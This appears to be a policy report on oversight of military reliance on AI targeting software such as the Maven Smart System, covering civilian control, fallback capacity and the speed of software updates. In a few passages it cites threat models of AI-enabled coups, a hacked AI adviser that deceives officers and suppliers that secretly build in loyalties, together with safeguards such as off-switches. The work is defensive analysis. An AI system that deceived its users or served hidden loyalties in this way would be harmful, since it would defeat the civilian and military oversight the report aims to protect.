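# Institutional checks on military reliance on AI in command and targeting

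## Military reliance on AI and who checks it now

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, find and rank possible targets, and suggest courses of action, including ways to strike those targets. Most of this software belongs to a class called AI decision-support systems, which leave the formal decision to a person. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) lists reported uses by Israel, Ukraine, Russia and the United States. This report examines who would notice, and who could object, if military staffs became unable to work without the software.

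Computer aids to military decisions are much older than AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) notes that air-defence crews have used them for decades to detect objects in the sky. Older programs, such as one that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, follow fixed rules and return the same output for the same input. Machine-learning systems extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and their users often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze and her co-authors are also wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software helps its user, which is not always true.

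### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle starts with setting objectives, continues with finding, checking and approving a target, and ends with striking it and assessing the result. Dorsey divides it into six phases, which need not run strictly in order. Much of the example below comes from *AI Decision Support Systems*, in which Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an imagined but plausible operation.

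1. Objectives. Political leaders and the commander decide what the operation is for. Software can simulate how a campaign might go or compare courses of action, but people choose the aims.
2. Target development. The software combines intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and civilians' social-media posts about troop movements. It produces a ranked list, and each entry carries a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby. Analysts are supposed to check the entries against other intelligence and establish that each is a lawful target.
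3. Capabilities analysis. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. The software pairs the available aircraft or artillery with munitions and estimates the effects, and the staff judge whether the estimates make sense.
4. Force assignment. Software can match an option against the forces that are free and in range. The commander, who may have other uses for the same aircraft, commits them.
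5. Execution. New intelligence suggests that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only forces already on station. The best munition now at hand has a larger blast radius, and the software updates its estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added risk to civilians, and the commander approves the strike or refuses it.
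6. Assessment. Software can help to sort the imagery and record the results. People judge whether the strike achieved its purpose and whether to order another.

According to Dorsey, militaries have adopted AI mainly in the target development, capabilities analysis and execution phases of targeting. Commanders' legal duties are also most demanding in these phases. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks that cause excessive civilian harm in relation to the expected military advantage, and the commander must judge this before approving the strike, often in a hurry.

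Although none of the six steps leaves the decision to the software, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the software has already shaped the decision by the time a person makes it. In the example, the commander chooses among options the program generated, using the program's own estimate of harm, and never sees the targets it ranked too low to show. Dorsey makes a related point about errors. Many people consider mistakes in decision support tolerable because a human will catch them later, but the human can do that only with enough time and independent information.

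### Two distinctions

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with no further human action. One example is a munition that circles over an area, finds a radar by its signal and dives on it. A program that marks a truck on drone video as a probable missile launcher and adds it to an officer's list is decision support.

Most of the special rules and talks that governments have devoted to military AI concern autonomous weapons. States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2013, but those talks do not cover decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways observe that Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, does not cover them either. A system that proposes a thousand targets for people to approve can therefore receive less formal scrutiny than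 a single munition that selects its own target.

The other distinction is between reliance and dependence. Reliance means using AI output as a basis for decisions. Dependence is reliance so deep that people can no longer do the task to the needed standard without the AI. Suppose an intelligence section starts each morning from a ranked list produced by software. If the software fails and the section can still build the list from raw reports by the afternoon, when the commander needs it, the section relies on the software but isn't dependent on it. Suppose that two years later the army has cut half the posts and the analysts who knew the manual method have moved on. The section is now dependent, because building the list by hand takes a week.

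The needed standard depends on the conflict. A list that takes a week to produce may be adequate in peacetime but useless in a fast war, so the same section can be dependent on the software for one kind of conflict and not for another. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry about deskilling, in which repeated deference to AI recommendations erodes an operator's ability to make complex assessments alone. Cutting analysts' posts would also reduce a section's ability to work without the software, even if every remaining analyst were sceptical of it.

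### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI-enabled command and targeting platform. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone surveillance footage. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir then built the wider platform, as Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* recounts.

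Palantir says the platform takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared sensors and intercepted signals. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, also lists troop records, logistics and supply chain status. Users see a digital map and imagery with potential targets in yellow boxes and friendly forces and no-strike zones outlined in blue. The AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes a weapons platform, such as an aircraft, and a munition for each target. Users can also follow the outcome in the same program, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, so the software now covers most of the targeting cycle.

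Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. How much selecting people can do depends partly on how fast recommendations arrive. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in March 2026 that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware relays that figure and adds that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people, reportedly matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 Iraq war. If those 20 people had to check 1,000 recommendations an hour, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation. This is only an illustration, because 1,000 an hour is a capacity and nothing shows that the corps ever worked at that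 rate. The staffing comparison is probably better evidence of dependence. Without the software, 20 people could not do the work of 2,000, so the Army would need to still have enough other people who know how to do it.

In the latest user count, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number of Maven users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by 22 September, after the war with Iran had raised demand (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). These figures are hard to reconcile with the "more than 20,000 active users" that Tom's Hardware reported in March, though one count may cover everybody with an account and the other only regular users. The Marine Corps says some 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August 2026 summit (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Until then, only listed units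 could use it, and only over the military's secret-level network. Since 1 October, all commands, including the reserves, can obtain accounts on any network their personnel are permitted to use.

Spending on Maven has risen as more people use it. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of people at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function (Albon (2024), *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The contract was worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised that ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, through 2029.

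On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the platform a programme of record by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. A programme of record has its own line in the Pentagon's multi-year budget plan, which protects it from the yearly uncertainty that experimental projects face. Feinberg also moved oversight from the geospatial agency to the Pentagon's chief AI office and gave future contracting to the Army. He wrote that he wanted to "establish AI-enabled decision-making as the cornerstone of our strategy".

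Palantir announced in 2024 that Maven had become a programme of record at the geospatial agency in 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2026), so Feinberg's order seems to have widened and secured a status that part of the effort already had. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Harper, writing eight days before it, mentioned the order but not its completion, and Vincent's report of 20 October does not confirm it either. In November the department renamed the AI office the Super Intelligence Office and said that existing programmes would continue as before, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that outside experts have since urged the office to publish more about its work, as its predecessor did.

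User numbers and budgets show reliance, but evidence of dependence would have to come from what Maven has displaced. There are only hints of that so far. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, who heads the AI office, said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. Terrill says the Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. An outage in Maven would stop this work unless the old systems still run and Marines still practise the old method. Mazol named secure computing capacity as one of the department's biggest challenges, which suggests that a force could lose some of its AI without any action by an enemy or a supplier.

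### Who can already object

Several people and bodies already have some power to refuse, delay or question the military's use of an AI system in command and targeting. The examples are American, but most democracies have equivalents.

- A commander can refuse a proposed strike, and remains responsible for its lawfulness whatever software the staff used, as Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, stress.
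- A military lawyer can advise against a strike, or find against a system in a legal weapons review, the check that a new weapon, means or method of warfare is lawful, which Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of its parties.
- A tester can report that a system fails under realistic conditions; in the United States the main one is the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation.
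- An inspector general can audit a programme or investigate a complaint from inside the department.
- A minister, or in the United States the secretary of defense, can stop a programme, attach conditions to it or, as Feinberg did on the secretary's behalf, speed it up.
- A legislature can withhold money, write conditions into law and summon officials; in 2022 an official blamed Congress for stalling a transfer of Project Maven, as Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, reported.
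- A court can rule once somebody brings a case, as the AI company Anthropic did in March 2026 after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk.

Some of the checks on military AI have recently become weaker. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the testing office, according to Brennan Center for Justice research cited by Tom's Hardware. His January 2026 AI strategy also lets a new board waive testing requirements that it regards as obstacles.

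Even at full strength, these checks would mostly miss dependence on AI. The commander and the lawyer review one strike at a time. A court acts only when someone sues, and it is hard to imagine who would sue because a targeting staff had forgotten how to work by hand. Testers come closest, since they can run a system with its network jammed or its data corrupted, but their job is to measure the system rather than how much the people around it depend on it. A legislature can ask about anything, but it needs someone to produce the answer.

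### Three designs

Three institutional designs could fill that gap, separately or together.

In this report, a standing review body is a permanent group of civilians and officers that examines military AI regularly, not only after an incident. Its advantage over an inquiry is that members who have followed a series of small changes to a system are in a position to judge the next one. But the body might have little effect if it lacks access to classified systems or if no one is required to respond to its findings.

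A force-balance assessment periodically measures how much of a force's work depends on AI and how much human capacity would remain without it. Its main measure is fallback capacity, the share of required output that the force can still produce with the AI switched off. If a staff must vet 100 targets a day and can vet 30 by hand to the same standard, its fallback capacity is 30 per cent. Whether that is enough is a military and political judgement.

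A review trigger is an event or threshold that obliges an institution to examine a system. The familiar trigger is the purchase of a new weapon, but software does not always set it off. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and Assaad and Dorsey describe how its operators turned it to targeting by experimenting. They argue that such a change of function takes a system outside its original approval and should trigger a new legal review. A government might also require a review whenever fallback capacity drops below a set level. The assessment would supply the figure, and the standing body would have to act on it.

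## Arguments for and against limiting reliance by institutions

All three designs assume that armed forces will not limit their dependence on AI without outside pressure. That can be true even if nobody is careless, because dependence can build up through decisions that each look sensible to the officer who makes them.

### How dependence builds up

The process probably starts with tempo. Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, expect more sensors, large numbers of autonomous systems and closer links between units to make the targeting cycle faster and more complicated. Software helps a staff keep up, and the staff's superiors then plan on the higher output. For example, if planners schedule aircraft for 100 targets a day, a staff that can vet only 30 by hand falls short, even if 30 was normal a year earlier.

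If software does most of the sorting, staffs will shrink, because a personnel office will want to move analysts to units that are short of people. The political scientist Risa Brooks, in War on the Rocks' *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, imagines senior leaders giving broad orders directly to machines, bypassing the subordinate commanders who now coordinate the work. Cutting these posts removes scrutiny as well as labour. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports the argument that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another.

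The people who remain get less practice at the manual method, and they may question the software less. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes users becoming more accepting of a system as it proves fast and consistent. Experiments on automation bias have tried to measure this tendency. How quickly skills fade is less certain. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) cites research suggesting that tools built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can undermine human thought and communication. However, *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) calls the true effect of such tools on thinking and decisions unexplored.

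Meanwhile, the headquarters rebuilds its procedures around the tool. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) discusses AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves. An agent that chooses which sources to query also determines what information reaches the commander, and agents that coordinate other agents can take over exchanges that staff officers used to manage. A headquarters that later switched the software off would have to rebuild those working relationships as well as the skills. It might also miss reasons to switch the software off, because commanders may judge the results of a strike through the same data systems that recommended it, as Annett and Giordano warn.

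Rival states face the same pressures, and each one's progress gives the others a reason to adopt military AI faster. Good Morning America (2026) quoted an assessment that the United States has better-performing military AI but that Russia is willing to introduce it faster because it cares less about the risks to civilians. Senior officials pass this urgency on to their departments. According to Small Wars Journal, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has said that the department has deployed too little AI in the past and now needs to integrate it rapidly.

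A commander could limit dependence on AI software by reserving a tenth of the staff's time for practice without it. Output would immediately fall by roughly a tenth, and superiors would notice. The practice would help only if the software failed for a long period. If the chance of that during a two-year posting were 5 per cent, 19 in 20 commanders would hand over having reduced their output for no benefit, while competitors for promotion who skipped the drills would have better figures. The force as a whole has more at stake, because if every headquarters uses the same platform, they all lose it together, and an enemy who can cause the outage will choose the worst moment for it. The commanders who could easily prevent dependence therefore have little reason to do so, since its full consequences would fall on those above them.

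### Civilian control when software does the staff work

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who knows more about the work and may want something different. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, applied the idea to civilian control of the military in his book *Armed Servants* (2003), which *Agency Theory* summarises. Elected civilians are the principals and the armed forces are their agents. Officers are "working" when they diligently do what civilians want and "shirking" when they do something else, even if they put great effort into it. Civilians decide how closely to monitor officers, and officers decide whether to work or shirk based on whether they expect civilians to detect and punish shirking.

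Feaver describes several ways civilians can monitor the military. They can restrict what they delegate, reward good conduct with more autonomy, or select officers they trust. They can also rely on "fire alarms" (warnings from outsiders such as journalists and think tanks) or "police patrols" (audits and inspections they start themselves). The most intrusive option is to take back the delegated authority. Close monitoring is burdensome, and the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* notes that civilians are likely to do less of it as the burden grows. Punishments range from budget cuts and forced retirement to courts martial. Most principal-agent theory assumes that punishment follows automatically once the principal discovers shirking, but Feaver does not, because armed forces are hard to punish.

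Civilian leaders delegate to officers, and with AI, officers delegate in turn to software that they can't fully inspect. Even an honest officer may therefore be unable to tell a minister why the staff recommended a target. Brooks expects AI to widen the gap between what officers and civilians know and to give officers new opportunities to shirk. She thinks civilians will need technical training to challenge military arguments based on AI. The software's supplier may know more than either group. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) observes that outside vendors, standardised tools and dependence on infrastructure reduce a public body's effective control over what it has delegated.

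Software that chooses which options a person sees also gains a kind of authority. The economists Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses this distinction to explain the software's authority in organisations generally. Feaver's test of civilian control is partly whether civilians' decisions are substantive or only nominal. A minister who chooses among three plans from the same program may fail that test even if no officer has disobeyed.

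Sanctions are harder to transfer from human agents to AI. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) sorts the principal's tools into incentives before the work, monitoring during it and enforcement afterwards, and stresses that principal-agent theory was developed around human agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) also cautions against carrying over the assumption that the agent has interests of its own. Because a program has no career to lose, any penalty has to fall on the people who bought, configured or used it, or on the company that supplied it. The program can also change after they have approved it, as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out, so their approval may not cover what the staff is using a year later.

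Feaver's theory fits dependence poorly in one respect, because a staff can become dependent while every officer does exactly what civilians asked. Civilians who monitor only for disobedience will therefore find nothing. Dependence also weakens civilians' strongest tool, taking back authority. If no staff can do a task without the software, a minister who orders the software turned off is also ordering the task to stop. Officers and the supplier know how much harm that would do, so they can take the threat less seriously.

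There is a case for involving both civilians and officers in a review. Officers know what a headquarters has to produce in war, which shortcuts staffs take under pressure and whether a drill without the software was realistic. But they value autonomy, and their promotion may depend on people who sponsored the system. Civilian members don't depend on the chain of command for good evaluations and can bring technical skills that the forces lack. They would advise elected leaders, who are entitled to decide how much risk the country accepts. As Feaver puts it, civilians "have the right to be wrong". Neither group is fully prepared for the task. Feaver and Kohn (2021), in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, write that most generals and admirals support civilian control but have thought little about how it works.

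### Five conditions for a working check

Feaver's account, applied to dependence on AI, implies five conditions for a working check.

1. Independence. Members need posts, pay and promotion that do not depend on the people who buy, run or sell the software. Otherwise an officer has to weigh each critical finding against the next posting.
2. Access to information. The body needs usage logs, classified test results, staffing figures and the results of drills with the AI switched off. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the military to buy only systems that meet standards for monitorability, which would help to supply the logs. Members must also understand what they see. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief recalls that Microsoft paid American "digital escorts" to enter code changes that engineers in China had written for US government systems. The escorts could see every change but often did not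 understand it, so they approved the work anyway.
3. Authority to stop or delay. Officers and suppliers will take a finding seriously if they expect consequences. A body that can only advise has to hope that a minister or a legislature will act. Power to delay might be enough in many cases, provided that anyone who overrides the delay has to do so in writing.
4. A trigger it does not have to wait for others to pull. Fire alarms work poorly for dependence, because nobody outside sees any harm until the software fails. The body therefore needs police patrols: reviews on a fixed schedule, or whenever a measurement such as fallback capacity crosses a threshold.
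5. Survival when leaders change. The research organisation Forethought, in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, points out that the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is only a directive, which the department could rescind at any point. A statute is harder to undo. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute* (2026) likewise argues that Congress should set the limits on military AI, rather than leave them to private contracts or pressure from the executive.

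These conditions can conflict. People with the clearances and expertise to use their access well often come from the department or its suppliers, which makes independence harder. If a body stops a favoured programme, the next defence minister has a reason to abolish that body. A timid body could survive for decades, so survival alone is poor evidence that a check works.

### Soldiers who can refuse

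Armed forces already have a check in soldiers' ability to refuse orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that anyone who wants to seize power by force today has to persuade soldiers to cooperate. Soldiers' reluctance to obey illegal orders has restrained rulers throughout history. AI systems that replaced soldiers and obeyed one person would remove that restraint. Forethought's later policy piece gives the example of South Korea, where various commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis.

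Davidson and his co-authors have in mind AI far more capable than today's, including robots that fully replace soldiers. A weaker version of their argument applies to decision support now. If 20 people with software can do the targeting work of 2,000, somebody who wants to run an unlawful campaign of strikes needs far fewer people to cooperate, and fewer people might leak it. The report also describes a hypothetical coup that needs no autonomous weapons. Most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it so that it tells all of them that the coup already has the army's support.

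Refusal is hard to reconcile with Feaver's theory, in which an officer who resists a lawful order is shirking even if the order is foolish. Forethought's argument for refusal is based on orders that are unlawful or would undermine democracy. Such orders are much less common than foolish ones, so soldiers' refusals can't be relied on to prevent ordinary bad decisions about AI.

*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers in the normal hierarchy, each in charge of a small group of autonomous systems. Alternatively, a large group of systems could need approval from several senior officials before acting together, perhaps with a court able to veto the order. The systems should also have a remote off-switch that is under human control and works even if the AI does not behave as intended.

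The report also recommends buying military AI from several providers, in case one of them has secretly built its systems to serve someone else. Buying from several companies offers little protection if they all use the same developer's AI to design their products, so Forethought wants the underlying AI to come from different developers too. Using several suppliers would help protect against sabotage or a supplier's withdrawal. It would do less for fallback capacity, since a staff with three AI systems to choose from is still dependent on AI if it can't work without one.

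Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but expects them to reduce the risk anyway, partly because some people would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. Some safeguards, such as the terms of a contract between a government and an AI company, are also hard for one side to remove alone.

### Whether human control is an illusion at machine speed

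Hill and Gerras argue that the American policy of keeping people in charge of AI-assisted decisions will probably fail in high-intensity war. Decisions will arrive faster than people can make them, and each delay will make the next recommendation more out of date. Officers can't slow the pace of the fighting, and military culture discourages giving up, so they will improvise. They may approve recommendations in bundles, accept them without the required scrutiny, or change the system's settings without permission so that it handles more cases automatically. Each of these clears the backlog while leaving a person formally in control.

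The Cipher Brief piece concludes, more harshly, that a reviewer in a fast operation can usefully notice that a target looks odd but cannot verify the reasoning behind it. When review becomes rubber-stamping, the force accepts the delay of human review and gets almost none of the safety. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly expects that people who hand over more tasks to AI will be unable to supervise everything it does and will have to trust it.

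The best reply to concerns about speed is that institutions can set limits in advance instead of working at machine speed. A standing review body would decide, over weeks or months, which kinds of target the software may propose and how many recommendations one officer may handle. It would not approve strikes. Suppose it required ten minutes of checking per target. One officer could then check six an hour, and a system that produced 1,000 an hour at full capacity would need about 167 officers. A government might refuse to pay for that many, but it would then be openly choosing a weaker check.

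The Cipher Brief accepts a version of this reply and recommends slowing a system or narrowing its scope until human review is real, or admitting that the system is effectively autonomous and designing controls to match. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes that commanders set the aims and limits of a mission while AI-enabled systems handle parts of the execution. Annett and Giordano suggest compulsory human checkpoints when a situation escalates, auditable decision logs, and levels of autonomy that vary with the risk. So far these are proposals. *Meaningful Human Command* illustrates its scheme with an imagined mission, and Annett and Giordano report no trial of their measures.

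Tempo also varies a great deal. A crew facing an incoming missile has seconds, while a staff planning tomorrow's strike on a building has hours, and some of the staff's haste comes from goals that commanders set themselves. Hill and Gerras are persuasive about the fastest operations, though they argue from psychology and a few examples rather than measurements. Their objection still holds as a warning about individual approvals, because above a certain rate of strikes, a human signature on each one is not evidence of control. A review body that only counted signatures would be misled.

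### Whether restraint loses wars

One objection to limits is that a country which restricts its own use of AI may lose to one that does not. The Cipher Brief argues that if an enemy lets machines observe, decide and act without a human step, its cycle will be orders of magnitude faster than one with a human step. Thepiece's figures come from cyber operations, where an industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it. This average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A defender who waits for a person to review each repair may be too late. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which calls on policymakers to act on autonomous targeting, also acknowledges a serious case for military AI, because it processes information at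 a scale and speed that no human team can match.

These figures are a poor guide to strikes, which can't be undone the way engineers can usually undo a bad repair to a computer network. The Cipher Brief treats cyber operations as the easier case for a similar reason. Speed also helps only if the recommendations are right. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that nobody can reliably predict how these systems will behave in conditions unlike their training, and a new war is likely to produce such conditions.

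A stronger reply is that a force can limit its dependence on AI without limiting its use. It could use AI on every target and still keep enough people trained to work without it, though this would require money for salaries and time for drills. Defense.info's *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence* (2026) describes proposals for exercises in degraded conditions and for AI training at every level of command, so that officers learn to challenge the tools and discard them when necessary. Such spending also has military value, because an enemy who knows that a force cannot fight without one platform will attack that platform.

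Limits on reliance still have drawbacks. Analysts are unavailable for other work while they keep up their manual skills, and a power to delay updates could hold back one that crews need that week. Forethought accepts that some of its rules may slow adoption and treats this as a real drawback, because protecting a democracy is of little use if it then loses to a foreign rival. This is a good reason to do most reviews in peacetime and to let a minister lift a delay during a war, for a limited period and on the record, but a weak reason to have no reviews. A government that never measures how well it can operate without AI can't know whether speed has made it stronger or only more fragile.

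### Human error and harm to civilians

People make terrible mistakes in war even without software. Brooks expects AI to offset some emotional and cognitive biases, and Annett and Giordano concede that greater autonomy can reduce certain human errors and mental overload. If a tired analyst is wrong more often than the program, requiring the analyst to work without it could get people killed.

One answer to the objection that people also make mistakes is that their errors vary from person to person, so colleagues may catch them, while a single program can repeat the same error in every headquarters that uses it. Software can also add to human error. CNAS warns that AI might select information that confirms what analysts already believe about an enemy. But neither point shows that people are more accurate overall. The objection still defeats any argument that a decision is better simply because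 a person made it. A review body would have to compare how staffs perform with and without the software. The comparison won't be easy. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, argues that reliability, transparency and past performance are not sufficient standards for systems that are probabilistic and often opaque.

AI might even spare civilians. Hill and Gerras suggest that a system designed to be sensitive to human risk could choose more compassionately than a person advised by AI. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which decision-makers saw job applicants as less human after hearing that an algorithm had selected them. An officer might react similarly to people whom software has marked as targets. This is speculative, since the research concerned hiring and Hill and Gerras offer no battlefield data.

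Whether AI protects civilians also depends on how commanders use it. If software cut the expected civilian deaths per strike by 30 per cent but also let staff carry out twice as many strikes, total expected deaths would rise by 40 per cent. A commander could instead keep the number of strikes constant and save lives, which is an argument against banning the software outright. This potential benefit also makes fallback capacity more important. If a force came to rely on AI to keep civilians safe, an outage in the middle of a campaign would leave it striking with less care than before, unless its staff could still do the checks by hand or its commanders were willing to stop the strikes.

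## Dependence through software updates compared with new hardware

A force can come to depend on AI by buying a new machine or by updating a program it already has. Suppose an army buys an artillery vehicle whose computer finds targets, so that two people can do the work of five. The army has to ask for money, wait for a factory, train crews and decide what to do with the old vehicles. At each stage, somebody outside the project can ask how two people would cope if the computer failed. Now suppose an update to a headquarters' targeting program adds a column that ranks targets, which analysts used to do themselves. A year later, the headquarters may depend on that column as much as the crew depends on its computer, even though nobody met to discuss the change.

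Defense.info describes a general shift from visible dependencies, such as energy and components, to dependence on software, which is far harder to detect and map. But governments also have to be able to act on the dependencies they find, and in that respect software is less clearly worse than hardware.

### The two routes point by point

The table compares a typical hardware purchase with a typical update to decision-support software.

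| Point | New hardware | Software update |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility in budgets | Usually has its own line, with a quantity and a price | Often falls under an existing licence or support contract |
| Time to reach the whole force | Usually years, because factories deliver in batches | Hours once approved, but approval can take months |
| Retraining | Crews take a course first, so everyone knows about the change | Users often start without a course and learn the new errors on the job |
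| Testing before use | Trials of a finished design, whose faults tend to repeat | Each version can behave differently, so old results may not apply |
| Shared failure | A design fault can ground a fleet, but other types keep working | Every headquarters on the same version gets the same fault at once |
| Who controls the change | Mostly the owner, who may still need the maker's parts | The supplier on its own servers, the force on a closed network |
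| Ease of reversal | Old equipment can stay in store, at a cost | The old version returns in hours, but lost staff and skills do not |

Even a separate budget line, such as the one Feinberg ordered for Maven, shows what a platform costs but very little about what it does. If the amount is the same two years in a row, a legislator could reasonably assume that little has changed, although several new versions of the software may have been released. A ministry that wants a new vehicle, by contrast, has to explain why the old one is inadequate.

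Software can spread fast once approved. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial chatbots, opened in December 2025 and had 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. That is more than half of the roughly three million people the Pentagon built it for. The portal handles unclassified work, so the figure is evidence of how fast a tool can reach a force, but not of dependence on AI in targeting.

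Users may need training after an update to a familiar program, even when it seems unnecessary. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias at Georgetown University, worries that the risk of such bias is slightly higher just after one model replaces another. Each model tends to make certain errors, and users learn over months which outputs to double-check. After a switch, they keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. A new version of the same model could cause a milder form of this problem, and fewer users would expect it.

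Testing methods also suit hardware better than software. The Pentagon has long rated new equipment on a scale of Technology Readiness Levels, from 1 (someone has observed the basic principles) to 9 (the system has worked in real operations). Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that the scale was meant mainly for hardware. Mechanical systems typically fail in predictable, repeatable ways. An AI model can reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. It can also become "un-ready" after deployment because engineers retrain it or its performance drifts. Browne and Bailey therefore want readiness assessments to cover version control, continuous monitoring and whether users understand the system's limits.

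Military Times reports that Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told a congressional human rights commission that small changes in input can substantially alter a statistical AI system's output. After trying a thousand cases, testers may therefore be less able to predict the next result than they would be with an engine.

One bad hardware part can also ground every aircraft of a type, but a force usually owns several types, and a worn part rarely breaks everywhere on the same day. A faulty software update, however, can reach every headquarters on the same morning. A force could reduce this risk by installing each update in one headquarters first and comparing its results with the others for a month, though the others would then get each update a month later.

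### The 30-day goal in the Pentagon's strategy

American policy leaves little room for such a month. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. In a section headed "AI Model Parity", he directs the chief AI office to arrange a delivery schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and makes this a primary criterion for future model purchases. Read literally, this requires the office to make 30-day deployment possible, but does not require any unit to install a particular model by day 30. Suppliers still have a strong reason to compete on speed, and Hegseth wants rapid model updates at every level of command.

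Hegseth accepts that this is risky. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Other instructions in the strategy would affect dependence more directly. Hegseth wants the department to redesign its procedures as if today's AI had existed when officers first wrote them, which would leave fewer manual procedures to return to. The AI office is to measure how much people use each AI system and what it does for the mission, and these figures will largely determine which capabilities get funded and which the department retires. If a seldom-used manual tool counts as one of those capabilities, it will score poorly on use even if it is the only fallback.

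Officials will also review the funding of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate AI". A drill in which a staff loses its AI halfway through might meet this standard, but a cautious commander could easily decide not to run one rather than risk a review. The unclassified text sets measures for speed, use and impact, but none for what a unit can do without AI.

So far the department has been much slower than 30 days. Software needs an "authority to operate" before it can run on a military network. Courtney (2026) finds in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that getting one routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services he studied, so existing procedures cannot meet the goal. An Army system also needs a separate assessment for each setting, so approval at a home base does not carry over to the field.

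The chatbot portal has had similar delays. In December 2025 officials promised that other companies' models would soon join Google's. Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* that ChatGPT was due to launch in early July. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and a second model, Grok, arrived on 31 August. Tucker (2026) writes in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT went through months of security testing before its launch.

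These were new suppliers, though, and an update from a supplier already on the network may go through much faster. Courtney suggests that the department could approve a whole platform, such as GenAI.mil, instead of each model on it. The department is also testing AI agents that fill in the authorisation paperwork. The current delay gives outsiders some time to ask questions, but only as a side effect. A security authorisation covers whether software is safe on a network, and nobody has to establish whether staff could work without it. If the department cuts the process to 30 days, this pause will disappear, and the strategy includes nothing to replace it.

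Courtney proposes matching scrutiny to risk. Chatbots and administrative tools would get an automated check within 72 hours, intelligence aids and logistics software would get a 15-day review, and targeting systems and autonomous weapons would go through the full testing process. This is sensible for security and reliability but would work less well for dependence, because a change in how a program is used can be enough to move it from one group to another. Maven began as an aid to video analysis, which would have put it in the 15-day group.

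### Five small updates

If a rule has reviewers examine each software update separately, they can miss a large change made through a series of small updates.

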